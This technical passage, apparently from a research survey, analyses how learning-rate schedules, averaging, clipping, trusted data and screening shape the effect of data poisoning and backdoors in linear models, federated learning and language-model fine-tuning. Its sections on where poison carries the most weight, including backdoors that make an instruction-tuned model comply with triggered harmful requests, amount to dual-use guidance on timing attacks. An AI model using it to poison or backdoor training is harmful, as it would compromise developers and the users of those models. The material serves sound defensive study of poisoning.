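(1/T)(1 − (1 − ημ)^(T − t + 1)).

The bracket is at most 1 when ημ ≤ 1. **Whatever the curvature, K altered examples therefore have at most K/T of the weight with a constant rate and full averaging, and at most 2K/T when only the second half is averaged.** A 1/(μt) schedule also gives equal weights, but only in directions where the designer has guessed μ correctly.

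The next table gives the largest share that 40 examples can have on the MNIST stream at μ = 1, with the starting model's share in brackets.

| Schedule | Last model | Average of second half | Average of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 18%, end (13%) | 12%, middle (23%) | 8.5%, start (43%) |
| Slow decay | 19%, end (2%) | 15%, middle (4%) | 21%, start (13%) |
| Fast decay | 38%, start (18%) | 41%, start (20%) | 48%, start (24%) |

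Under the constant rate, averaging reduces the adversary's share partly because the model learns less. If the designer raises the rate to 0.007 and averages over the second half of training, the starting model's share is 13%, the same as without averaging, and the adversary's share is 14.5%. So averaging itself accounts for a little over half of the drop from 18% to 12%. The benefit grows with curvature. At μ = 4, the adversary's share falls from 55% to 19% with averaging over the second half, and to 10% with averaging over the whole run.

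Averaging suits schedules whose last model gives the most weight to recent examples. Under fast decay, it increases the weight of the early examples, which already dominate the last model and dominate the earlier models even more. At this curvature, the proposal would not have protected the schedule that Wang and Chaudhuri found most vulnerable. Even at cμ = 1, where the last model weights all examples equally, half averaging raises the best 40-example share from 10% to 14%, and full averaging raises it to 33%.

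An example's weight in the full average is also its weight in a fully-online attack, up to a factor of T, because both sum the example's influence over every model. Averaging a constant-rate learner therefore moves the best place to attack from the end of the stream to the start.

Decreasing the learning rate linearly to zero has much the same effect as averaging, but doesn't require a second copy of the model. If the rate falls from 0.01 to zero over the 400 examples, the rates add up to 2.0, as under the constant schedule, and the starting model again keeps about 13% of the weight. The 40 positions with the most weight are in the middle of the stream and together have 12%. The noise is 0.0021σ², compared with 0.0025σ² under the constant schedule.

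### Averaging under corrupted data

No published experiment seems to have tested the proposal against an adversary who chooses positions. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) repeats it as a possible defence but does not test it. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) found that a moving average of a neural network's weights is competitive with specialised methods for learning from wrong labels, but nobody had chosen those labels to do harm.

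The closest results come from linear regression, and they show that averaging alone is not enough to limit the effect of corrupted records. Pesme and Flammarion corrupted more than half of the responses in a synthetic dataset, some of them by 1,000. Averaged gradient descent on the squared loss was not competitive. On the absolute loss, whose gradient does not grow with the size of the error, the same averaging came close to the performance of a learner trained without the corrupted records. An average can reduce the adversary's share to K/T, but that share can still ruin the model if the records can take any value.

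*Robust Linear Regression for General Feature Distribution* (Norman, Weinberger and Levy, 2022) comes nearer to the proposal by combining the rate 1/(λt), averaging over the second half, and the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. If an adversary corrupts a fraction α of the responses by any amount, the expected squared error still falls as 1/((1 − α)²T), up to a logarithmic factor when the learner has to estimate the average features. But in both papers the adversary acts without seeing the actual records and corrupts each one with the same probability. It cannot choose which positions to corrupt, so the proof doesn't answer the question that Wang and Chaudhuri left open.

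Their proof does help with choosing c. A corrupted record on the linear part of the Huber loss adds no curvature, so the curvature the designer can count on falls to 1 − α times its clean value. Norman and colleagues compensate by dividing c by 1 − α, which makes it about 11% larger when 10% of the records are corrupted.

### Shuffling, larger constants and offsets

Shuffling prevents the adversary from choosing where the altered examples appear, but it does not remove them from the data. On the MNIST stream, it brings the average share of 40 altered examples below 10% under all three schedules. The share varies more under fast decay, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points compared with 0.7 under the constant rate, because an altered example may come first by chance. A designer who relies on shuffling should therefore still prefer fairly even weights.

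A learner that has to keep up with a live stream can shuffle only within a buffer, and this helps little unless the buffer is long compared with the learner's memory. Under the constant rate at μ = 1, the memory is 200 steps. If the learner collects 100 records at a time and shuffles each batch, an adversary that puts all 40 of its records in the last batch gets about 16% of the weight on average, only slightly less than the 18% without shuffling.

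When the earliest examples carry the most weight, the natural remedy is a larger c. On the MNIST stream at μ = 1, raising c from 0.25 to 1 equalises the weights and cuts the largest share of the total weight that any 40 examples can hold to 10%. It also removes the starting model's influence entirely, unless the designer adds an offset t_0.

Adding an offset without increasing c can look more effective than it is. With c = 0.25 and t_0 = 40, the best share also falls to 10%, but the starting model keeps 55% of the weight. That leaves only 45% for the stream, and its first 40 examples still account for 23% of that.

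A stronger regulariser has a similar effect to a larger c because it adds curvature in every direction. It doesn't help in flat directions if the designer sets c to η_0/λ, as Wang and Chaudhuri did, because c then falls as λ rises. It can also reduce accuracy. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020), strongly regularised models were difficult to poison, but their accuracy on the targeted class after clean training dropped from 99% to 92%.

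None of these changes suits a learner that has to track a value that shifts over time, so its designer has to protect the end of the stream from poisoning some other way.

### Trusted data and screening

A designer with some trusted records can put them where the weights are largest. This works much better at the start of a fast-decay stream than at the end of a constant-rate one, because the weights under fast decay have a sharp peak that a few records can cover, while those under the constant rate slope gently. If the first 40 examples under fast decay are trusted, the best 40 positions left to the adversary have 11% of the weight, down from 38%. If the last 40 under the constant rate are trusted, the 40 before them still have 15%, down from 18%. Halving the adversary's share under the constant rate takes 139 trusted records.

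Each trusted record counters more of the adversary's influence when the model takes a larger step on it. At ten times the constant rate, 40 trusted records at the end would cut the adversary's best share to about 2%. But the model would then depend almost entirely on those 40 records, and its noise would be about ten times as high. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) studied a milder version in neural networks that many devices train together. The attack planted a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger. When the honest devices raised their learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5, the backdoor's peak accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points and its duration by up to 80%. A rate of 0.2 was enough for a large improvement, with similar accuracy on the main task.

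Even a final batch of trusted emails won't repair the weight of a rare word that none of them contains.

Without trusted data, the designer can check the records in the positions that carry the most weight. As before, 40 checks by hand at the start of the fast-decay stream achieve far more than 40 at the end of the constant-rate one.

Automatic filters can check every record in the stream, and Wang and colleagues studied when such filters withstand attack. One filter rejects any record too far from the centre of its labelled class. If the limit is loose enough to admit inputs near zero, the adversary can reach its target quickly by sending small inputs in any direction. No attack can reach the target if the limit is tight enough to reject every record that would push the model towards it. Another filter, called Slab, measures distance only along the line between the two class centres, and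 Wang and colleagues concluded that it may be highly effective overall.

These filters need clean data to calculate the class centres, and an adversary can design poison that passes them. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) demonstrated such attacks on models trained offline, including one trained on the Enron emails with 3% poisoned data. A stricter filter at the positions with the most weight is a reasonable compromise, since rejecting clean records there slows learning less than rejecting them everywhere.

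### Clipping gradients

Clipping shortens any gradient above a set length to that length, which limits how far one record can move the model in a single update. In the delivery-time example, the estimate is 30 minutes and the learning rate is 0.1. With gradients clipped at 10, a false record of 58 minutes raises the estimate by 1 minute instead of 2.8, while a genuine record of 38 minutes still raises it by 0.8. In logistic regression with bounded features, gradients already have a maximum length, so clipping them at a greater length would change nothing.

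Even after clipping, a gradient does more harm at a position with a large weight than at one with a small weight. Clipping also limits the corrections from honest records, so it can slow recovery, as the bounded gradients of logistic loss do.

*Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay* (2026) gives a guarantee against an adversary who can choose which steps to corrupt. At each step, the adversary sees the current gradient but not future data, and may replace the gradient with anything, up to q times in T steps. For noise with finite variance, the theorem bounds the final model's excess loss by a term proportional to q/T, a term proportional to √(q/T), and similar terms that don't depend on the adversary. The harm therefore disappears if the altered fraction shrinks to zero. The learner must know an upper limit on q beforehand and take smaller steps when that limit is larger.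 Because the bound has large constants (1,024 and 256), it shows how the harm grows with q but gives little idea of its size in a real system.

A differentially private learner clips gradients and adds random noise to them. According to *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), this had helped against some targeted attacks but was ineffective against the paper's own attack, which slightly changes training images to lower a neural network's overall accuracy. Limiting each example's influence on the model does little when many examples shift it in the same direction.

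### A test with marker examples

The calculation treats the loss as a parabola, so the designer needs to check it on the real learner. One way is to place the same harmless marker examples at different positions, retrain each time, and see how much of their effect reaches the final model. For a spam filter, the markers could be four ordinary emails that contain a chosen word and carry the wrong label. The designer puts them in the first tenth of the stream, retrains, moves them to the second tenth, and so on. For each run, the designer also trains a second model from the same starting point, with the same schedule and order but with the correct labels, then measures the difference between the two models' raw scores on a fixed set of new emails containing the word. Raw scores work better than accuracy because a real shift in the weights may not change any prediction.

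At μ = 1, the MNIST rates predict that under fast decay, markers in the first tenth will have about 15 times the effect of markers in the last tenth. Under the constant rate, the predicted ratio is about one sixth.

To compare schedules, the designer should scale them so that their learning rates have the same total, then adjust the offset or the shape until clean accuracy also matches. If no setting matches both, the designer should run the comparison twice, once with equal totals and once with equal accuracies. If the ranking changes between the two, it depends more on the constants than on the shapes of the schedules. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) used a similar control for language models. The experiment started from several stages of training but used the same learning rate for all of them, to separate the effect of the rate from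 that of the amount of clean data already seen.

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, show that an unmatched schedule can make a backdoor defence seem to improve a model's accuracy. BackdoorBench, a benchmark for attacks and defences on image classifiers, trained the models for three of its sixteen attacks with a schedule whose first cut was due just as training ended, so the rate never fell. These models were unusually inaccurate before any defence, and fine-tuning them to remove the backdoor seemed to improve their clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues applied fine-tuning and two related defences to twin models trained with at most ten poisoned images. For one attack, the twins gained 1.84 percentage points of clean accuracy under the original schedule but lost 0.78 under a schedule in which the rate fell. Swapping the schedules of two attacks reversed the sign of the accuracy change for both,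 so the apparent benefit came from the schedule and not from removing a backdoor.

The marker test can go wrong in similar ways, and most of them leave a trace:

- If the effect is the same at every position under every schedule, the software may be shuffling the data, as scikit-learn does by default.
- If it is close to zero everywhere, the model may already agree confidently with the markers' labels, so that they produce almost no gradient.
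- If it hardly fades under any schedule, the markers may contain a feature that no other record has, which leaves only the regulariser to erase them.
- If doubling the number of markers doesn't roughly double the effect, they have pushed the model so far that the position weights no longer describe it.

Repeating the test with different orders of the honest data shows how much of the pattern is due to chance. The test measures only the influence of ordinary records, but an adversary can optimise what it inserts. The designer should therefore also run an actual attack at the positions with the most weight before trusting the schedule.

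## Where the argument holds and fails in neural networks

The position weights rest on the assumption that each later step brings two slightly different models closer together. This holds when the loss curves upward, as a strongly convex loss does everywhere. A neural network's loss can also curve downward in some directions, and along those directions each step moves the two models further apart.

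A few poisoned examples early in training can therefore steer a neural network, but not a logistic regression model, towards a different solution, where it stays even if all the later data are clean. Both kinds of model can also learn the poison and later forget it. The learning rate affects learning, forgetting and steering in different ways, and many experiments measure only their combined result.

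### Curvature that pushes models apart

After an adversary alters an example, each later training step multiplies the gap between the poisoned and clean models by 1 − ημ, where η is the learning rate and μ is the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of −1, this factor is 1.1, and the gap grows nearly sevenfold in 20 steps.

The growth stops once the models reach a region that curves upward, but by then they may be heading for different minima. The loss ¼(w² − 1)² has minima at −1 and 1 and a hump at 0, where the curvature is −1. Suppose a learner starts at 0.02 and follows the exact gradient at a constant rate of 0.1. It reaches 0.13 after 20 steps and 0.69 after 40, and settles at 1. If an adversary lowers the starting point by 0.03, the learner settles at −1 instead, and further honest training keeps it there. The same shift after 20 steps has no lasting effect, because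 the learner stays to the right of the hump. After 40 steps, the adversary would need a shift of more than 0.69 to make the learner settle at −1.

Downward curvature also changes which examples have the most influence. For gradients of equal length, a later example has more influence than the one before it only if the reciprocal of the learning rate grows by less than μ per step. When μ is negative, a constant or falling rate cannot meet this condition, so earlier examples have more influence under all three schedules. A rising rate can reverse this, and many networks begin training with one, called a warm-up.

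Lowering the rate to 0.01 gives the adversary more time, because the learner takes about 190 steps to reach 0.13, but each altered example moves the learner only a tenth as far. This hurts an adversary who can alter only a fixed number of examples. An adversary who controls a fixed fraction of the stream loses almost nothing, because ten times as many altered examples arrive while the learner is near the hump.

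### What stability bounds cover

In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016) prove bounds on how much changing one training example can change the expected loss on any test input. They compare two runs of stochastic gradient descent on datasets of n examples that differ in only one, and average the difference in loss over the random order in which the runs visit the examples. Their aim was to show that the model performs about as well on new data as on its training data, which follows when this average difference is small.

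For convex losses, suppose that no gradient is longer than L, the curvature never exceeds β and no learning rate exceeds 2/β. Steps on shared examples then never widen the gap between the two runs, and a step on the differing example widens it by at most 2Lη_t. Each step uses that example with probability 1/n. Since a gap between two models changes the loss by at most L times its length, the expected difference in loss is at most

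(2L²/n)(η_1 + η_2 + … + η_T).

For non-convex losses, steps on shared examples can multiply the gap by up to 1 + η_tβ. If the rates are at most c/t, a gap that opens at step t can grow by a factor of roughly (T/t)^(βc). This is the erasure factor for fast decay with μ = −β, except that it now amplifies. For losses between 0 and 1, the resulting bound grows, apart from constant factors, as

T^(βc/(βc + 1))/n.

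With βc = 1, the bound grows as √T. With a much larger βc, it grows almost in proportion to T.

Both bounds rely on random order, so neither describes an attack. In the non-convex proof, a gap that opens in the first few steps could grow very large, but a randomly placed example is seldom used that early. An adversary who chooses to alter the first example removes that protection.

The convex bound can rank schedules in the wrong order. In Wang and Chaudhuri's MNIST experiment, fast decay has the smallest sum of learning rates, so it looks safest under the bound, but their attacks did the most harm to it. Its initial learning rate is 0.25, which is 61 times its average of about 0.004.

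### Influence measured over a training run

Wang and colleagues (2024) used the influence product to estimate how much each training batch affected the final loss of Pythia-410M, a language model with about 410 million weights. They trained the model on 1% of the Pile, a large collection of text. Influence was very high for a brief period at the start of training, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end.

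The learning rate in this run rose for 2,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve. Wang and colleagues divide each score by the learning rate at the step where the batch arrived, so the reported scores leave out much of this schedule's effect. The divided scores reflect the batch's gradient and how much of the batch's effect later steps erased.

If the curvature is positive, erasure alone makes such scores rise towards the end under any schedule, even fast decay with cμ = 0.5, where early examples have the most weight. The rise therefore doesn't show that late poison does more harm. If the cosine curve ends at zero, the learning rate is 50% of its peak halfway through the decay and 2.4% with a tenth of the decay left. An example at that later point would need about 20 times the score of one halfway through to have the same actual influence.

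Erasure can't explain the early peak, since it should make the first examples count least. Wang and colleagues attribute the peak to the gradients, which are large for about the first 2,000 steps and then shrink quickly. They estimate curvature from the gradients, so the small gradients later in training also imply little erasure.

The scores may exaggerate this peak because they are calculated as if the run used plain stochastic gradient descent, a simplification that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The run actually used AdamW, which rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, and it clipped gradients to a maximum length of 1, so large early gradients didn't produce proportionally large steps.

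The peak also isn't evidence of amplification. The method estimates curvature with the Gauss-Newton approximation, a sum of squared terms that is never negative, so it cannot detect downward curvature.

For non-convex losses, Wang and colleagues prove that the error of the underlying formula stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts, provided the learning rates fall as 1/√t from a peak proportional to 1/√T. But under those rates, the influence of a single example shrinks as T grows, so in a long run the error could be much larger than the influence and still be within the limit.

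Retraining experiments support the method better. Wang and colleagues trained a small image network on MNIST for ten epochs (full passes through the data), then repeated the training with single examples removed. Their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the true effects of removing an example from the last epoch, and 0.68 with the effects of removing it from every epoch.

They also changed the training of Pythia-410M directly, by choosing texts whose gradients best matched those of a validation batch. Choosing texts this way only before step 2,000 and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from doing so throughout training. Limiting it to the initial period of high influence, which lasted less than 4% of training, gave about half. These results are stronger evidence than the scores that the start of training matters, but the experiment improved the data rather than poisoning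 them.

The pattern also depends on the model's starting weights. GPT-2 models trained from scratch went through the same three phases. When an already trained GPT-2 was trained further, the late rise did not appear on the Pile but did on WikiText-103, a smaller dataset, where Wang and colleagues suspect overfitting.

### Examples that help at first and harm later

In the one-dimensional quadratic model, an example always pulls the final model towards itself, and only the strength of the pull varies. In a neural network, the direction of an example's effect on other examples can also change during training.

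*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a two-layer linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. The network first learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and later dogs from cats. While it is learning the first distinction, the "dog" example helps it with "sparrow", since both are animals. When it starts separating mammals from birds, the "dog" example makes it worse at "sparrow".

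Lee and colleagues measure influence by sampling many models near a given point in training. If the models that do better on one example also tend to do better on another, the two examples help each other. During a transition, some of the sampled models are in the old solution and some in the new one, which adds a term to the covariance between the two losses:

p(1 − p) × (change in the first loss) × (change in the second loss),

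where p is the share of models in the new solution. If the losses differ by 2 and 1 between the solutions, the term is 0.5 when the models are evenly split and 0.18 when the split is 90 to 10. Influence can therefore peak during a transition and can change sign if the two losses move in opposite directions.

To check that the peaks in influence reflect real effects, Lee and colleagues retrained the network, removing an example only during short windows. The loss changed most when they removed it during its peak influence. They report that influence in language models also changes suddenly at known stages of learning, for instance among tokens that act as delimiters.

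An adversary attacking such a network has to choose where in the training stream to place its poison and match the poison's content to the stage of training at that point. The learning-rate schedule affects where the stages fall in the stream because, when steps are small, progress depends roughly on the sum of the learning rates so far. With a falling rate, the early stages take relatively few examples and the later ones take many more.

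### Early damage and large initial rates

Earlier work showed that bad data at the start of training can permanently harm a network. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019), Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained image networks on blurred pictures before switching to sharp ones. If the blur lasted too long early in training, the networks never fully recovered. Temporarily turning the pictures upside down had no lasting effect, so the harm depended on what the altered pictures kept the network from learning.

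Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) later found critical periods in deep linear networks and showed that they depend on the network's depth and the structure of the data. This kind of steering therefore does not require a complicated architecture. But blurring alters every picture for many epochs, whereas the adversary considered here alters only a few examples. A falling learning rate could also add to the damage from blurring, because sharp pictures shown to the network later would change its weights less.

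The initial learning rate can affect what a network learns as well as how fast it learns. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate in Training Neural Networks*, added small, easily memorised patches to CIFAR-10 images. A network with a low initial rate memorised the patches immediately and did worse on unmodified images because it relied on the patches. A network with a high initial rate did not learn the patches until the rate fell.

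A patch of this kind resembles a backdoor trigger. The result suggests that poison might have little effect while the learning rate is high but work well after it drops. Position weights can't predict this, because they treat every pattern as equally easy to learn at every rate. However, Li, Wei and Ma's experiment had no adversary and did not test how long a network remembers a patch after the patch disappears from the data.

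Andriushchenko and colleagues took up the general idea in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2023). *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* uses that paper to argue that high learning rates can also protect against backdoors.

### Learning and forgetting a backdoor

*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, by Lachnit and Karame, tests whether that argument holds under attack. In federated learning, a server sends a model to many devices, each device trains it on its own data, and the server averages the results. The main experiments train an image network on CIFAR-10 using 100 devices, 10 of them malicious, with 10 devices taking part in each round. The attack begins after 1,000 rounds, when the model has nearly converged, and lasts 200 rounds. Honest training then continues for 4,000 more rounds.

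The honest devices' learning rate sets how strongly their updates oppose those of the malicious devices. Suppose both groups have gradients of the same length that point in opposite directions. If a tenth of the devices are malicious, they need more than nine times the honest rate to move the model in their direction. Raising the honest rate raises the rate they need, and a very high malicious rate can destroy the model, including the backdoor.

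Lachnit and Karame raised the honest clients' learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 and, in separate runs, raised weight decay (a regulariser that shrinks the weights) from 0.0001 to 0.001. The table shows how each change affected four published attacks. Backdoor accuracy is the average attack success rate during the attack, at the attacker's most effective setting. Lifespan is the number of rounds after the attack for which the backdoor still works on more than half of triggered inputs.

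| Attack | Higher rate: backdoor accuracy | Higher rate: lifespan | More weight decay: backdoor accuracy | More weight decay: lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | −4 points | −87% | −2 points | −96% |
| Chameleon | −52 points | −100% | −5 points | −70% |
| DarkFed | −41 points | −97% | −14 points | −100% |
| FCBA | −32 points | −100% | −10 points | −62% |

For A3FL, the network learned the backdoor almost as well at the higher rate but forgot it much sooner. For the other three attacks, it also learned the backdoor less well, so the shorter lifespan may partly reflect weaker initial learning. A backdoor that never reaches 50% success has a lifespan of zero, however slowly the network forgets it.

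The weight-decay results fit the earlier argument about rare features. Clean images don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to correct the weights that respond to it, and much of the forgetting is due to weight decay. Weight decay therefore has a large effect on how long the backdoor lasts but only a small effect on how well the network learns it.

More honest steps per round helped too. Increasing the number of local epochs from 2 to 20 shortened the lifespans by more than 91%.

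In these runs, the honest rate also fell by 0.1% per round. The sum of these rates is finite, so the honest rounds after the attack never add up to more than about 300 rounds at the initial rate. A backdoor that survives that much training could remain indefinitely. Runs with a constant rate showed the same benefit from higher rates.

Lachnit and Karame also changed a schedule directly. In the original A3FL experiments, the honest devices' learning rate dropped to 0.002 just as the attack began, which made the attack look stronger. With a constant rate of 0.02, backdoor accuracy after the attack fell by about 42% and the backdoor's lifespan by up to 79%, while clean accuracy fell by up to 9.7%. The test shows that the drop mattered, but because the constant rate was ten times as high during the attack, it doesn't separate the effect of the schedule's shape from the effect of the rate's size.

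In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) varied a different rate, the one by which the server multiplies the average of all the devices' updates. A high server rate strengthens both honest and malicious updates. In their test on CIFAR-10, the network learned the backdoor faster at high server rates and forgot it faster once the attack stopped. At a rate of 0.1, it learned the backdoor more slowly but kept it longer. They recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6.

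The quadratic model reproduces this trade-off. If each round keeps a fraction 1 − m of the old model, then after A rounds of attack and R honest rounds, the attack rounds have a weight of

(1 − (1 − m)^A)(1 − m)^R.

The attack and the recovery in BackFed each last 300 rounds, so the remaining weight is largest, at 25%, when m is about 0.0023. At ten times that value, the remaining weight is 0.1%, because the honest rounds erase nearly everything. At a tenth of that value, it is 6%, because the model learned little from the attack. A lower rate therefore makes a backdoor last longer only if it is still high enough for the network to learn the backdoor.

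BackFed's result is compatible with the finding by Li, Wei and Ma that a high learning rate stops a network from memorising patches. Li, Wei and Ma raised the rate of the individual training steps. The server rate only rescales the resulting update after each device has finished training, so it doesn't prevent a malicious device from memorising its trigger.

Dao and colleagues set the server rate to 0.1 for defences that use one, and their own test found that the backdoor lasted longer at that setting. Some of those defences might therefore look better at a higher rate. Both federated studies also begin their attacks near or after convergence, so they measure learning and forgetting but provide little evidence on whether early poison can steer a network.

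### Schedules hidden in attack comparisons

Comparisons between backdoor attacks can also mix up the effect of the attack with that of the learning-rate schedule. In BackdoorBench, the learning rate never fell for three attacks (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware), while most of the others use a rate that falls along a cosine curve. Xu and colleagues traced this to schedules meant for longer runs. The original runs lasted 600 to 1,000 epochs and lowered the rate at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400. BackdoorBench kept those settings but stopped at epoch 100.

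This difference alone changes the accuracy of a network trained with almost no poison. Switching from the constant rate to the cosine curve raised the accuracy of WaNet's nearly clean twin from 91.5% to 94.2%. The reverse switch lowered the accuracy of the twin for BadNets, another attack, from 93.7% to 91.1%. These figures measure clean accuracy, so they don't show whether a falling rate makes a backdoor easier to learn or harder to forget. Testing this would require swapping the schedules in the same way and comparing attack success before and after further training on clean data.

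Learning rates vary even more across federated studies. Among the 15 papers that Lachnit and Karame surveyed, those that held the honest devices' rate constant set it between 0.001 and 0.1, and several others changed it during training. The choice can determine whether an attack looks durable. With its original settings, the A3FL attack left a backdoor that lasted 994 rounds against a defence called FoolsGold. With a higher learning rate on the honest devices, more local epochs and smaller batches, the backdoor lasted 8 rounds, although the adversary had retuned its own settings in response. Clean accuracy during the attack was about 85% in both cases.

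## Timing and learning-rate decay in language-model training

Language models also learn from a stream. During pretraining, the long initial phase of training, they process an enormous collection of text in batches, most of it only once. But their developers rarely use the 1/t rule that did worst in Wang and Chaudhuri's experiments.

Training normally starts with a short warm-up, during which the learning rate rises to its peak. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, report that the rate then usually follows a cosine curve down to 10% of the peak, as in GPT-3, Llama 2 and Pythia. Linear decay to zero worked better in their experiments. A model with 610 million weights reached a lower loss when trained on 80 tokens (word pieces) per weight with linear decay to zero than when trained on 200 per weight with linear decay to 10%. Another common schedule, warmup-stable-decay,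 holds the rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only near the end.

All of these schedules spread the learning more evenly than 1/t does. In a run of 10,000 steps, the first 1% of steps account for 53% of the summed learning rate under 1/t, but only 2% under linear decay to zero. An adversary therefore gains much less from poisoning the start of a language model's training under these schedules than under 1/t. The effect of poisoning the end of the run depends on how low the rate goes.

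### The final weights as an average of updates

Most language models train with the optimiser AdamW, which combines rescaled gradients with weight decay. Bergsma and colleagues extend an observation by Wang and Aitchison that the resulting weights are a moving average of past updates. If λ is the weight decay and u_t is the rescaled gradient, one step gives

θ_t = (1 − η_t λ) θ_{t−1} + η_t λ x_t, where x_t = −u_t/λ.

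This has the same form as the update for the delivery-time estimate, with λ in place of the curvature μ. The share of update i in the final weights is therefore

c_i = η_i λ (1 − η_{i+1} λ) ⋯ (1 − η_T λ).

Four updates are enough to see what decay does to these shares. The values of ηλ here are far larger than in real training.

| ηλ at the four steps | Starting weights | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Update 4 |
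|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 13% | 9% | 14% | 24% | 40% |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 30% | 20% | 22% | 18% | 10% |

The last update has the most influence under the constant learning rate. The falling rate spreads influence much more evenly across updates, with the largest share going to one in the middle.

A more realistic case has a peak rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.1, which Bergsma and colleagues used for a model with 610 million weights. If we ignore the warm-up, the formula gives these shares over 48,000 steps.

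| Schedule | Starting weights | Last 10% of updates | Last 1% of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Under 0.01% | 62% | 9% |
| Linear decay to 10% | 0.5% | 13% | 1% |
| Linear decay to zero | 0.8% | 5% | 0.05% |

An adversary who controls the last 1% of updates has about 180 times as much influence when the learning rate is constant as when it decays to zero. If the rate decays only to 10% of its peak, the adversary has about 20 times as much influence as when it decays to zero.

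When the learning rate decays linearly from a peak of η to zero, the update with the largest share comes a fraction 1/√(ηλT) of the run before the end. In this example the fraction is 32%, so that update comes about two thirds of the way through training.

The formula for these shares counts only the shrinking due to weight decay. It omits another important part of the erasure, because each update depends on the current weights and later data can therefore correct what earlier data taught the model. Bergsma and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the average as a conceptual model. For slow decay on MNIST, the same simplification made the best point to attack seem earlier than it was, and the shares for a language model should likewise peak too early.

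### Which data the finished model fits best

Bergsma and colleagues ran finished models on their own training batches, in the original order, to see which batches each model predicted best. Models trained with a constant learning rate or with decay to 10% had strongly overfitted to the last batches. The model trained with decay to zero had not, and its loss was lowest on batches slightly before the end.

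Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, named this measurement the training re-evaluation curve. To test whether the curve's low points are good places for useful data, they trained models with 610 million weights on 50 billion tokens, including 5 billion from a mixture rich in code. For each of three schedules they trained ten models, each with the code mixture in a different tenth of the run. Under all three schedules, models learned code best when the mixture was placed where the re-evaluation loss was lowest.

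When the schedule cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, that position came before the cut. The ordinary training loss kept falling after the cut, so a designer looking only at that loss might have put the code in the wrong place.

The update shares alone did not predict the curves well, because early updates had faded more than their shares implied. Multiplying the square root of each share by a power of the fraction of training completed gave curves that correlated with the measured ones at about 0.98. The exponent must be fitted on smaller models, so the correction describes the extra fading without deriving it from the data's curvature.

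Bergsma and colleagues use the curves to explain why ending training on a set of school maths problems helped Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights but not the one with 405 billion. For the larger model, this final phase lasted only about three steps, while the learning rate fell from an already tiny value to zero. The model could hardly have learned from the problems, although it may also have had less to gain.

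In a further test, a model with 3.9 billion parameters was trained on another 18 billion tokens, including a 1.3-billion-token block with extra mathematics. Placing the block halfway through worked better than placing it at the end at all three peak learning rates tried. These tests used harmless text, so they show which placement helps a model retain ordinary data, not how long it would retain a backdoor.

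### Poison at the start, at the end and spread out

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, provides the most direct test of timing under different schedules. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that already followed instructions, in a single pass over 1,000 or 10,000 examples. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. For each poisoned example, the data also contained a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal.

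The learning rate was either constant at 5 × 10⁻⁵ or fell linearly from that value. Souly and colleagues put the poisoned examples and the matching refusals at the start, at the end, or at random positions among the other data.

| Position of the poison | Constant rate | Linear decay |
|---|---|---|
| Spread out | Most effective | Most effective |
| End | Effective with about 100 or more poisoned examples | Ineffective |
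| Start | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |

Late poison failed under linear decay, which is consistent with the small learning rates at the end of training. With 10,000 examples, 100 poisoned examples and their 100 refusals fill the last 2% of the run. If the rate falls to zero, it averages 1% of its starting value during that period. With 1,000 examples, they fill the last 20%, and the average is 10%. Late poison was also ineffective in that case.

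Souly and colleagues attribute the weaker attack under linear decay to the low learning rate at the end of training. Linear decay also halves the learning rate summed over training, which could weaken any attack, but poison spread throughout training worked about equally well under both schedules, so their explanation is the likelier one.

The effect of poisoned examples seen early in training mostly disappeared as training continued. The attack success rate is the share of triggered requests that the model complied with. In a longer test, further training on clean data brought this rate close to zero after 100,000 examples, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Under linear decay, later steps erase less, so the effect of early poisoning should last somewhat longer, but any such effect was too small to make the attack reliable.

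Souly and colleagues did not test a block of poisoned data in the middle of training. Under linear decay, both the update shares and the re-evaluation curves suggest that data has the most influence well after the start of training but before the end. Linear decay might therefore not protect against an attacker who can place poisoned data anywhere in the run.

The success of spread-out poison is harder to explain with the position weights. Under a constant rate, the last examples have the most weight, so concentrating poison there should work better than spreading it out. The calculation assumes that the effects of poisoned examples add up, even within the same batch. In a separate experiment with Pythia, Souly and colleagues found that the model needed more poisoned examples when each poisoned batch contained more of them. They suggest that the model must take a certain number of successive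 steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor.

AdamW's rescaling may add to this effect. It limits the length of each step, so sixteen similar poisoned examples in one batch cannot move the model sixteen times as far as one would. Spreading them over sixteen batches gives the model more steps to learn from them.

### The 20-example anomaly

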